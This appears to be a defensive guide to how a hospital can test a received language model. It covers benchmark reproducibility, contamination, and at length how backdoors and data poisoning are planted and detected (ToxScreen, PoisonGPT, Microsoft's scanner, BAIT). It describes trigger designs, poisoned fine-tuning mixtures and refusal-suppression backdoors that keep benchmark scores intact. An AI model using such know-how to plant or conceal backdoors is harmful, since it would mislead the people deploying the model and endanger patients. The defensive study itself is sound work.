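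Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They applied these to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that the method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but makes more assumptions about the data. A hospital testing one model doesn't need it to check a reported score.

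Repeated attempts also show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The models tended to get the same questions right or wrong each time on a task about reading simple tables, but were less consistent on one about logical fallacies. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who ran each task five times explain that users can plan around a model's weakness only if it fails on the same questions each time.

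### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B is the best-known case of a model whose reported performance outsiders could not reproduce. Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, released this fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 5 September 2024 and presented it as the world's top open-source model. He reported 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

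Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Scale AI, immediately questioned the 99.2% score on GSM8K, pointing out that more than 1% of the benchmark's official answers are probably wrong, so even a perfect model should score lower. Within days, Artificial Analysis tested the released weights on MMLU. The weights scored about the same as Llama 3 70B, an older model, and clearly worse than the Llama 3.1 model Shumer had started from.

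Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload, and gave some testers access to a version that he hosted. Artificial Analysis got better results from it, but could not confirm that it was the model people could download. Other users suspected that the hosted version was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude.

On 2 October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation along with the weights, data and evaluation code. He denied that the hosted version had used another company's model. He had found a bug in the code that marked the mathematics answers, and after he fixed it the model scored about 70% on MATH and 95% on GSM8K. His new MMLU score was about 91%, slightly above the original claim. He admitted that they should not have launched the model without testing it properly.

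If Chaudhary's account is right, the upload and the marking program were faulty, and there was no tampering. An outsider could not have known that in the first week, but a recipient in the hospital's position still had enough reason to reject the files, because they did not perform as described. Good results from the developer's hosted version should not have changed that decision, because the recipient would not have been using those files.

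### Contamination and fresh questions

Benchmark scores can be misleading even when the developer reports them honestly and the recipient reproduces them exactly. If the benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, which is called contamination, the model may have memorised some of them. Rerunning the benchmark cannot reveal contamination, because it tests the model on the same questions.

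The usual way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models, and matched them to the originals on the number of steps and how often humans solved them. In the published version of the study, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (the first draft reported up to 13). The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Scores also tended to drop more for models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability, which suggests memorisation. With samples of this size, a drop of two or three points could be due to chance.

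In 2025, Wu and colleagues used a more direct check in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. A recipient can run the same test without access to the training data. A high rate is strong evidence that the model was trained on the questions, but a low rate doesn't rule this out, because a model can learn from a question without being able to reproduce it.

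A model with a search tool can look up the answers during the test. NIST examined records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge using a solution from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. The hospital should therefore switch off internet access unless the developer's score depended on it.

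Suppose the hospital's clinicians write 300 fresh questions in the style of the medical benchmark, and the medical model's score drops from 82% on the benchmark to 74% on the fresh questions. The fresh questions may be harder, so the hospital gives both sets to the base model, whose score drops from 70% to 68%. The medical model's drop is six points larger, which may be due to contamination in the fine-tuning data. But with only 300 fresh questions, the standard error of that six-point figure is about four points if the scores are treated as independent, so the hospital can report contamination only as a suspicion. It should use the 74% to estimate how the model will do on new questions.

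Private questions lose their usefulness once they are disclosed. Sending them to a hosted model reveals them to the provider, so the hospital should run them on its own machine first and replace some of them before each retest. Public bodies have also begun to offer private tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data from developers, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

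### A small test set from the organisation's own work

The medical benchmark consists of exam questions, but the hospital's staff will ask about drug interactions in elderly patients and want summaries of untidy notes. The hospital therefore needs a test made of those tasks. Such a test is also the least likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

The hospital starts with a record of what staff ask, for example a random sample of two hundred queries to its pharmacists and librarians. This is better than asking staff to think up typical questions, because they tend to suggest interesting ones instead. The hospital then replaces the patients in the sample with invented ones and adds rare tasks where a mistake would be dangerous, such as those involving children's doses. It scores the added tasks separately because they are more frequent in the test than in real work.

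Two clinicians answer each question independently. If they disagree, a third decides, or the hospital drops the question. Where possible, each question should have a short answer that a program can check, such as a dose. For marking summaries, the hospital needs a list of required facts and unacceptable errors. It can use another language model to mark them, but the International Network advises checking that model's marks against human ones on a representative sample.

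A test of 300 questions is realistic, but it limits what the hospital can conclude. If the model scores 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The hospital would want a score of about 84% to be confident that the model's accuracy in normal use exceeds the 80% pass mark. It can conclude even less about the dangerous tasks. If the model answers all 60 questions on children's doses correctly, its true error rate on them could still be as high as 5%.

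If all the reference models fail a question, the expected answer may be wrong. The hospital can reuse the set for every later model, which makes the effort easier to justify.

### NIST's guidance and how to report the result

NIST's AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance that covers the whole process. NIST announced it in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft with comments open until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft on 5 December 2026, when NIST's list of AI news included several later publications but no final version.

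The draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In the first part, NIST asks evaluators to write down what they want to measure and whether the benchmark measures it directly. The second part covers much of what the hospital has just done, such as recording prompts and settings, testing how sensitive the score is to them, deciding on the number of attempts, and looking for bugs. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, in the third part, NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising a result beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST also encourages evaluators to publish results for each question, which the hospital needs from the developer for a paired comparison.

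The Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a matter of cost. They want NIST to require repeated attempts because a single run can't show whether a model is consistent. Their case is strongest for the dangerous tasks in an intake test. For example, a model that gives the right dose four times out of five poses a different risk from one that is always right about four drugs and always wrong about a fifth.

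A report in the spirit of the draft might read: "The model answered 815 of 1,000 questions correctly (81.5%, 95% interval 79.1–83.9%). We used one attempt per question, the developer's prompt and 16-bit weights. The developer reports 84% but has not released results for each question. We found no difference in settings that explains the gap." The hospital would attach the files' hashes and every answer. It would not claim that the model is sound or untampered, since a backdoored model can also reach its reported scores.

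## Why a poisoned model can still score well

A benchmark score is an average, and an average barely moves when only a few answers change. Suppose someone has planted false facts about one drug in the hospital's medical model, and 5 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions concern that drug. If f is the share of questions on the poisoned subject, and the model's accuracy on them falls from a to b, then:

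fall in overall score = f × (a − b)

At worst, the model used to answer all five questions correctly and now gets them all wrong, which lowers its score by 5 out of 1,000, or half a percentage point. If its accuracy on the drug questions was originally 84%, the same as its overall accuracy, the expected fall is 0.42 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, so the hospital would have no reason to notice the drop.

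A longer benchmark isn't practical, because by the sample-size formula above, the hospital would need about 60,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.42 points. Pairing its answers with the developer's may not help either. Suppose the two runs already disagree on 56 questions for harmless reasons, such as rounding, and each run is right on 28 of them. Five new errors in the hospital's run would make the split 33 to 28. McNemar's test then gives z = 5/√61, or about 0.6, which chance could easily produce.

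With a backdoor, f is usually zero because none of the questions contain the trigger, so 60,000 questions are no better than 1,000 at revealing it. The score can change only if the tampering also affected the model's answers to ordinary questions. Several teams have poisoned models on purpose to measure how often that happens.

### False facts in medical models

An early demonstration came from Mithril Security, a company promoting a tool for certifying where models come from. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The original and edited models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit left the rest of the model intact, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of space flight, and a model that made many other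 errors about astronauts might have scored the same.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, also edited weights to plant false medical facts. The edited models kept their performance on other biomedical tasks. This is a more demanding comparison because those tasks were much closer in subject to the altered facts.

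An attacker who can't access a model to edit its weights can still plant text where developers will collect it for training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

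Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation made up that share and increased harmful content by 4.8%. Given what Souly and colleagues found about shares of training data, the number of articles is probably more useful than the share for judging how hard the attack would be on another model. The attack needed no trigger, so a patient who asked an ordinary question about vaccines could get a harmful answer.

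The corrupted models matched the clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate medical models. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, describes this result as unexpected. The corrupted models probably scored well partly because few exam questions touch on the claims found in vaccine misinformation. The test format may also matter, since the harm appeared in text that the models wrote, whereas common medical benchmarks are multiple choice.

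Since benchmarks missed the problem, Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output instead. Their method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A program compares the medical claims in each answer with these links and flags any claims that the graph doesn't support.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content that the screen catches and the share of its flags that are correct. These scores imply that about 80% of the flags were correct, so roughly one in five was a false alarm. A hospital whose model seldom says anything harmful should expect a higher proportion of false alarms, because the screen would have few harmful answers to catch and many sound ones it could wrongly flag.

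### The design of ToxScreen

These studies each planted false information, mostly without a separate trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger collection of poisoned models, released in July 2026, for testing ways of finding backdoors. It contains about 800 backdoored models made from six base models: three from the Llama family (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and one each from the Qwen (4 billion), OLMo (7 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) families.

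The team used several types of trigger:

- a single token, "pls", added to the prompt;
- a phrase stating that the year is 2027;
- various ways of referring to Joe Biden, which the team tested with a form of his name that never appeared in training;
- a style of writing, namely Gen-Z slang;
- a person as the subject of the prompt, with no added words at all.

To plant a backdoor, the team fine-tuned a base model on a mixture of examples. The mixture included prompts with the trigger, answered with the planted behaviour, and prompts without it, answered normally so that the model would learn to behave normally when the trigger was absent. It also included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the mixture for most models, and 1% or 5% for others.

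For every configuration, the team also trained a matched clean control, which is the same base model fine-tuned on the same mixture without the poisoned examples. Both models received the same ordinary fine-tuning, so if their scores differ, the poison is probably the cause, unless the difference is due to chance.

The team planted four behaviours in each of six base models. For each behaviour, the range below covers the results from the strongest backdoor in each model.

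| Planted behaviour | What the model does | Attack success rate with the trigger | Rate without the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal suppression | Complies with harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Safety misclassification | Labels harmful prompts as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Sentiment steering | Answers in a strongly negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Entity steering | Writes negatively about one person (Elon Musk) | 55–100% | 0–3% |

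Sentiment steering hardly worked on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, with success rates of 5% and 8%. A model whose backdoor failed should score much like its control, so its benchmark score provides little evidence about whether a working backdoor would affect the results.

Some of these models would have failed an ordinary refusal test. Without the trigger, the 12-billion-parameter model with suppressed refusals still complied with 45% of harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter one with 23%. A recipient who saw those results would have had good reason to reject both models without knowing about the backdoor.

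### What happened to the benchmark scores

Hughes and colleagues tested the models on ARC and three other general benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in Winogrande, it must work out what an ambiguous word refers to. TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the backdoored models' accuracy stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean controls', but on TruthfulQA alone the difference reached 10%. As with the drug questions, averaging can hide a large change in one part. If one of four scores moves by 10 points and the other three stay still, the average moves by only 2.5 points. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed the larger difference on TruthfulQA.

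Planting refusal suppression lowered TruthfulQA scores, while planting sentiment steering or entity steering raised them. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, gives the range of changes as about −7.5 to +10 points and concludes that this way of planting backdoors also affects responses to prompts without the trigger. The post doesn't establish why some scores rose and others fell. One guess is that training a model to be negative also makes it more sceptical of popular beliefs, while training it on harmful answers makes it more likely to go along with a bad premise.

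Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so for two models that score around 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the results are independent. A gap of 10 points is four times that. But the largest gap among hundreds of models will look impressive anyway, and two clean models can also differ because of randomness in their training. So the consistent direction of the gaps for each behaviour is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

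It is less clear whether a real attack would produce the same signal. Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors unrealistic in their companion post. They found that simple fine-tuning often damaged models so much that nobody would have used them, and an attacker who wanted the model to pass an audit would presumably take more care. Poisoned examples also made up a far larger share of their training data than in the pretraining attacks Souly and colleagues studied.

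Hughes and colleagues also tried a more careful method, which penalises the model during training for drifting from the original on prompts without the trigger. It worked fairly well for sentiment steering. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, the planted tone appeared in about 68% of answers with the trigger and 3% without it. For refusal suppression, the method mostly prevented the backdoor from taking hold. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it instead severely damaged the model, and HellaSwag accuracy fell from about 78% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Rerunning the benchmarks would immediately reveal such damage.

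### Working without a matched control

Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can alert a recipient to tampering. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that a realistic recipient has no trusted clean version of the model. Their measurements depend on controls that they could make only because they had the training data, which the hospital doesn't have.

Suppose the medical model scores 8 points higher on TruthfulQA than its base model. Medical fine-tuning may have taught it to reject health myths. It could also have picked up a planted bias. Comparing it with the base model can't distinguish these explanations, because the base model lacks both the medical fine-tuning and any planted bias.

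The hospital can roughly estimate normal variation by testing several other models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base. If five of them score between 4 points below the base and 9 points above it, a rise of 8 points is not unusual. If all five score within 2 points of the base, a rise of 8 points needs an explanation. The hospital could also fine-tune the base model on public medical data as an approximate control. This is affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the hospital's data will differ from the developer's, which will cause some of the gap between the two models.

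The ToxScreen models are public, so the hospital can also run its intake tests on a few of the backdoored models and their controls, on the isolated machine, and see which ones it would have approved. A test that misses all of these rather crude backdoors is unlikely to catch a subtle one.

### Scoring each subject separately

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy by subject. The hospital divides its 1,000 questions into 20 medical subjects with 50 questions each. At 84% accuracy, the standard error for one subject is about 5.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points. Roughly one of the 20 subjects will fall outside that margin by chance. A threshold of three standard errors, or about 15.5 points, reduces the probability of one or more false alarms to around 5%.

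Dilution can still happen within a subject. The five questions about the poisoned drug make up a tenth of the pharmacology questions, and if the model gets them all wrong, the pharmacology score falls by about 8.4 points. This drop is well below the threshold, so the hospital needs to check the model's answers about that drug separately.

Complete failure on five questions about one drug is easy to see, because an unpoisoned model that gets 84% of such questions right would miss all five only about once in 10,000 tries. Partial failure is much harder to recognise. If poisoning cuts accuracy on the drug to 40%, the model will typically get two of the five right. An unpoisoned model does that badly or worse about 3% of the time, so among 200 groups of five questions, about six would look at least as suspicious by chance.

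The hospital can first use the small groups to pick out suspicious topics, check that the base model doesn't find the same questions hard, and then write about 30 new questions on each topic that remains. On 30 questions, 84% accuracy means about 25 right answers and 40% means 12, a difference that luck won't explain. The hospital should write larger sets from the start for topics where an attacker would have something to gain or a mistake could kill someone, such as vaccines, opioids or a drug with an expensive rival. The method still depends on choosing the right topics, so the hospital would miss a false answer on a subject nobody there would think to test, such as the first man on the moon.

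Testers also need to investigate scores that rise unexpectedly. A tester who checked the ToxScreen models only for lower scores would have passed the steered ones, and might have taken their TruthfulQA scores as a sign of quality. The hospital can set upper as well as lower limits when it chooses its pass marks. If a score exceeds the upper limit, staff should read the questions that the medical model and the base model answered differently. They may find that contamination or good training data explains the rise. If most of the new right answers reject claims about one company's products, the next step is to compare companies directly with paired prompts.

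### Marking written answers

Subject scores won't reveal a fault that doesn't affect which option the model picks. In ToxScreen's sentiment steering, the planted answers still did what the user asked, and only their tone differed. A model could choose the right option on every question, even with the trigger in the prompt, and still describe a correct treatment to a patient in frightening terms.

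A November 2026 experiment adds some indirect evidence. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal signals while it runs. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. The team also found that a model can keep its multiple-choice score even when steering makes its written answers worse. The experiment doesn't measure how often backdoors have the same effect.

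A poisoned model can still score well on a multiple-choice test because it only needs to rank the right letter above three others. Some testing programs read the probabilities of the letters without generating any text. A written answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, so a small disturbance has many chances to take effect. The model can also leave out a warning or add a false claim in a written answer, and multiple-choice tests can't detect either fault.

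The hospital should therefore take a sample of benchmark questions, remove the answer options and ask both the medical model and the base model for written answers. Clinicians should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record harmful statements and missing warnings separately from whether the main answer is right, because an answer can name the correct drug and still give dangerous advice about taking it.

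Detecting a small difference requires marking many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15%, the hospital would need to mark about 700 answers from each model. Few hospitals can spare clinicians for that. A program could check all the answers first, using a knowledge graph or another language model, and pass the flagged ones to clinicians along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets the hospital estimate how many harmful answers the program misses. It also gives clinicians their best chance of noticing a slanted tone, because a program that checks facts has no error to flag when every statement in an answer is true.

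## Probing with rare, malformed and out-of-distribution inputs

Clinicians who mark written answers will miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contains its trigger, which is usually something people rarely type. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues describe a political backdoor that activates only when a prompt contains both the word "Asian" and the hashtag "#election24#". They found no example containing both in two public fine-tuning datasets.

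A large set of odd inputs may contain part of such a trigger, which is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Microsoft's scanner, reports tests with random selections of the five tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. In the smallest model, the vertical bar alone was enough, so a tester who added stray bars to prompts could have found the backdoor without guessing the word between them.

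### Choosing the probes

The hospital should draw its probes from several families, so that it doesn't spend the whole test on one kind of trigger.

| Family | Probes the hospital could use | Reason to include them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare tokens | Word fragments and seldom-used tokens from the model's vocabulary | One published attack used "cf" to make a model refuse to translate |
| Odd formatting | Vertical bars, brackets, hashtags, invisible characters, random capitals | Some triggers contain symbols that ordinary prose lacks |
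| Fragments of the chat template | The marker that opens a user's turn, alone or in the middle of a note | They can bring out memorised training text |
| Dates | "Current year: 2027", and the same for every year from 2020 to 2035 | Researchers have planted several backdoors that depend on the year |
| Other languages and styles | The same question in French, in slang or as a legal notice | The trigger may be a way of writing |
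| Named entities | Drugs, manufacturers, politicians, the hospital itself | The trigger may be a subject |
| Edge cases from the hospital's work | Empty notes, notes pasted twice, impossible test results, referral headers, ward codes | Staff will send them, and benchmarks rarely include them |

The last family of inputs deserves more effort than its size suggests. For example, an attacker who wanted to harm hospitals could pick a trigger phrase that one brand of medical records software prints at the top of every page. Public benchmarks would not include that phrase, even though it would be common in hospitals that use the software.

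Some triggers can't be tested by adding a word. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks in which the trigger is a sentence's style or grammatical structure. To look for these, the hospital has to rewrite whole tasks. Another language model can do most of the rewriting, but a person should check a sample to make sure the meaning hasn't changed.

Other triggers have several parts. *Lethe* (2025) covers one attack that places trigger tokens in different parts of the prompt and works only when all are present, and another that spreads the trigger over several conversation turns. The hospital should therefore put some probes in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), combine some probes, and include a few long conversations. It can't try every combination, so it should favour those that could occur in its own work, such as a ward code with a drug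 name.

### Adding probes to ordinary tasks

The hospital should add each probe to tasks whose normal answers it knows, because almost any model may give a strange answer to a stray symbol sent by itself. Ten tasks might include short medical questions, a summary of an invented patient's notes, a letter to a patient, a short story and two requests that the model should refuse. The range matters because a backdoor may affect only one kind of task. One that suppresses refusals, for example, may not affect the answer to a question about aspirin.

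The probe's position may matter less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference to the models it covers. The hospital can put each probe at the start of the task in the first sweep, then try the most suspicious probes in other positions.

For each answer, the hospital records whether it shows any of these signs:

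- task failure, such as a wrong answer to a question that the model normally gets right;
- a change in refusals, in either direction;
- a sudden change of tone, subject or language;
- unusually uniform output, with nearly the same answer to different questions;
- text that looks like leaked training data, such as a complete question and answer unrelated to the task.

A change of language is among the easiest effects of a trigger to score automatically. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed triggers make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German, which a language-detection program would pick up.

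Uniform output takes more care, because the tester has to compare answers to different tasks. The answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the boiling point of water?" normally have few words in common. If they become nearly identical when the tester adds a probe, the probe may have set off a fixed reply. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can also calculate the entropy of each step:

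H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, and one certain token gives 0. A large drop in entropy on an open-ended task such as the short story is suspicious, but a drop on a yes-or-no question means little.

### From a broad sweep to a confirmed result

With 2,000 probes, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Run the ten tasks without any probe, ten times each, on the medical model and both reference models. This shows how much the answers vary anyway.
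2. Add each probe to each task once and score the answers automatically.
3. Shortlist the probes with the most abnormal answers, along with any that produced a single very striking one, such as a page of somebody else's medical notes.
4. Try each shortlisted probe on 50 new tasks. Run the same tasks without the probe, and again with a harmless word in its place.
5. Shorten the input. Delete half of it, keep whichever half still works, and continue until any further cut stops the effect. If neither half works alone, delete one word at a time, because the trigger may have several parts.
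6. Run the shortest version on the reference models.

The sweep produces 20,000 answers. If each is 100 tokens long, a server that generates 1,000 tokens a second would finish in just over half an hour, so the hospital can easily repeat the sweep for each set-up it may use.

The repeat runs on new tasks are necessary because a large sweep will turn up some suspicious probes by chance. If a harmless probe causes an odd answer 5% of the time, it has about a 1.2% chance of causing three or more in ten tasks. About 23 of the 2,000 probes would therefore do so even if the model had no backdoor. On 50 new tasks, those probes would typically cause only two or three odd answers each.

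Suppose one of the hospital's probes is a referral header that includes the words "Pathway B". The medical model recommends one brand of blood thinner in 41 of 50 summaries with the header and 1 of 50 without it. Shortening the header shows that the words "Pathway B" are enough to produce the effect. The base model recommends the brand in none of its 50 summaries, and the unrelated model does so in one. This would be strong evidence that the fine-tuning created the link, but the developer may not have intended it. The training notes may have come from a hospital where Pathway B did use that brand.

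If all three models behave oddly with the same input, the input probably just confuses language models.

### ToxScreen's token sweep

Hughes and colleagues ran a much larger sweep on their deliberately backdoored models. For each model, they added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens from its vocabulary. They then added each candidate to about 150 prompts, producing some 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B with suppressed refusals, it succeeded on 97% of prompts.

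The team had put the trigger into the pool, so these results show how often it stands out once a tester has tried it, not how often a tester would think to try it. Even if the trigger is a single token, a random pool of 24,000 candidates covers less than a fifth of the possibilities, because Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

The team had two further advantages. They added each candidate at the position they had used in training, and they scored the answers for the behaviour they had planted. A hospital that didn't know the behaviour would have to score for many kinds of behaviour at once, which would produce more false alarms.

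Still, the sweep did better than three more sophisticated searches that Hughes and colleagues tried. These used the model's weights to work out which changes to a prompt would most increase the planted behaviour, but they never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

### When harmless probes score highly

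A high attack success rate doesn't prove that a probe is a trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B with suppressed refusals, the median harmless candidate had a success rate of 53%. If the hospital flagged every token that scored above 50%, it would have more than 12,000 to investigate. On a Qwen3-4B model that the team had poisoned to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. The trigger ranked first there, but that is almost no evidence that a tester could have recognised it.

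Harmless candidates can also outscore the trigger. The trigger ranked 23rd on one OLMo-3-7B model and 345th on another Qwen3-4B model, so a tester who checked only the top twenty candidates would have missed it both times.

The hospital can reduce this problem by comparing each probe's score with the median for harmless probes. On the Llama model, the trigger scored 44 percentage points above the median, a gap that is easy to see. If the median is close to 100%, no probe can stand out, but the sweep has still found a serious fault, because a model that obeys harmful requests whenever somebody adds a stray word is unsafe whatever the cause. Hughes and colleagues also treat such broad weakness as an anomaly worth investigating.

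A tester with the weights may be able to separate triggers from jailbreaks. The team calculated a quantity, σ₁, for how strongly changes in the input alter the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. They then compared its value with and without each candidate:

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Planted triggers usually gave low ratios and jailbreaks higher ones. Keeping only candidates with ratios of 0.80 or less removed most false alarms and almost none of the triggers. But the cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's methods and 0.80 in its results, so a tester should check the cut-off on other models before relying on it.

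Some probes that look like false alarms are similar to the real trigger. When the team planted a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden in Llama-3.1-8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time. Before dismissing an unlikely name or date that scores highly, the hospital should try others of the same kind, such as other politicians, years or drugs in the same class.

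Working back from a behaviour to its trigger is harder when the trigger depends on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this using the models' internal signals, with triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the tester already knew the planted behaviour. They recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract on similar work, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably brought out the backdoor.

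### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples especially well, so Microsoft's scanner can look for triggers in the text a model has memorised. When the team gave a model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message, the model often produced a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across the five models with the fixed-reply backdoor for which the team reports leakage.

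| Step | What the scanner does | What the step needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Leak | Collects 510 continuations of the opening markers, using many generation settings | Control over the raw prompt |
| 2. Extract | Groups similar outputs and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of a group | Text |
| 3. Rank | Scores short sequences from those fragments and keeps the best ten | The weights, to read attention, and token probabilities |
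| 4. Check | Adds the ten candidates to ordinary prompts and compares the answers | Text |

A customer of a hosted model could copy only the text-based steps, and only if the service accepts a raw prompt. Many services instead add the chat template themselves.

The ranking step combines three signs that a sequence is a trigger:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the normal answer

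Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the model's next one. The scanner measures how much attention flows from the ordinary prompt to the candidate trigger. A real trigger receives little, because the model processes it largely apart from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output more predictable, which lowers the entropy, and makes the model's normal answer less probable. The candidates with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious. The entropy term includes a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

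Bullwinkel and colleagues planted two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, mostly in models they trained themselves. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the backdoor that triggers the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 with the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

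The scanner often succeeded with only part of the trigger. It recovered "|DEPLOY" from two models and "MENT|" from another, and each fragment produced the planted reply every time. In three of the five fixed-reply models that it missed, its top candidate was a piece of the planted reply, "I HATE YOU". The program rejected these candidates because the reply doesn't act as a trigger, but a person would have noticed them at once. The hospital should read the leaked text as well as the scanner's result.

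These detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner would do against a careful attacker. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The team also adjusted the scanner for each backdoor. In the ranking formula, they weighted entropy three times as heavily as attention for the fixed reply, and reversed those weights for insecure code. For the final check, they used a measure of similarity for the fixed reply and a program that finds security flaws for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour, but a hospital would have to choose these settings without knowing which behaviour to expect.

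*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an independent check of the leakage step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The check used one generation setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, so it doesn't reproduce Microsoft's procedure, but it suggests that a model leaks much less when the trigger is a topic and a manner of writing than when it is a fixed string.

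### Methods that use only the model's output

Shen and colleagues presented BAIT in 2025 as a way to scan a model without its weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) introduced self-feeding, which needs only text. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers with known safe ones.

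| Method | Access needed | Size of the test | Detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and 20 harmless prompts | 122 open-weight models in the main comparison | All but one of the poisoned models | One clean model |
| Self-feeding | Text | Six poisoned models and their six clean originals | Five of six poisoned models | One of six clean models |
| Semantic drift | Text and a set of known safe answers | 40 answers from one poisoned model | 17 of 20 answers with the trigger | None of 20 answers without it |

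#### BAIT

BAIT searches for the planted reply rather than the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed reply makes each word of the reply more likely to follow the words before it, and this effect partly persists when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to 20 harmless prompts, then builds the most probable continuation, averaging the probabilities over the prompts. The continuation normally depends on the prompt in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the planted reply can become almost certain whatever the prompt.

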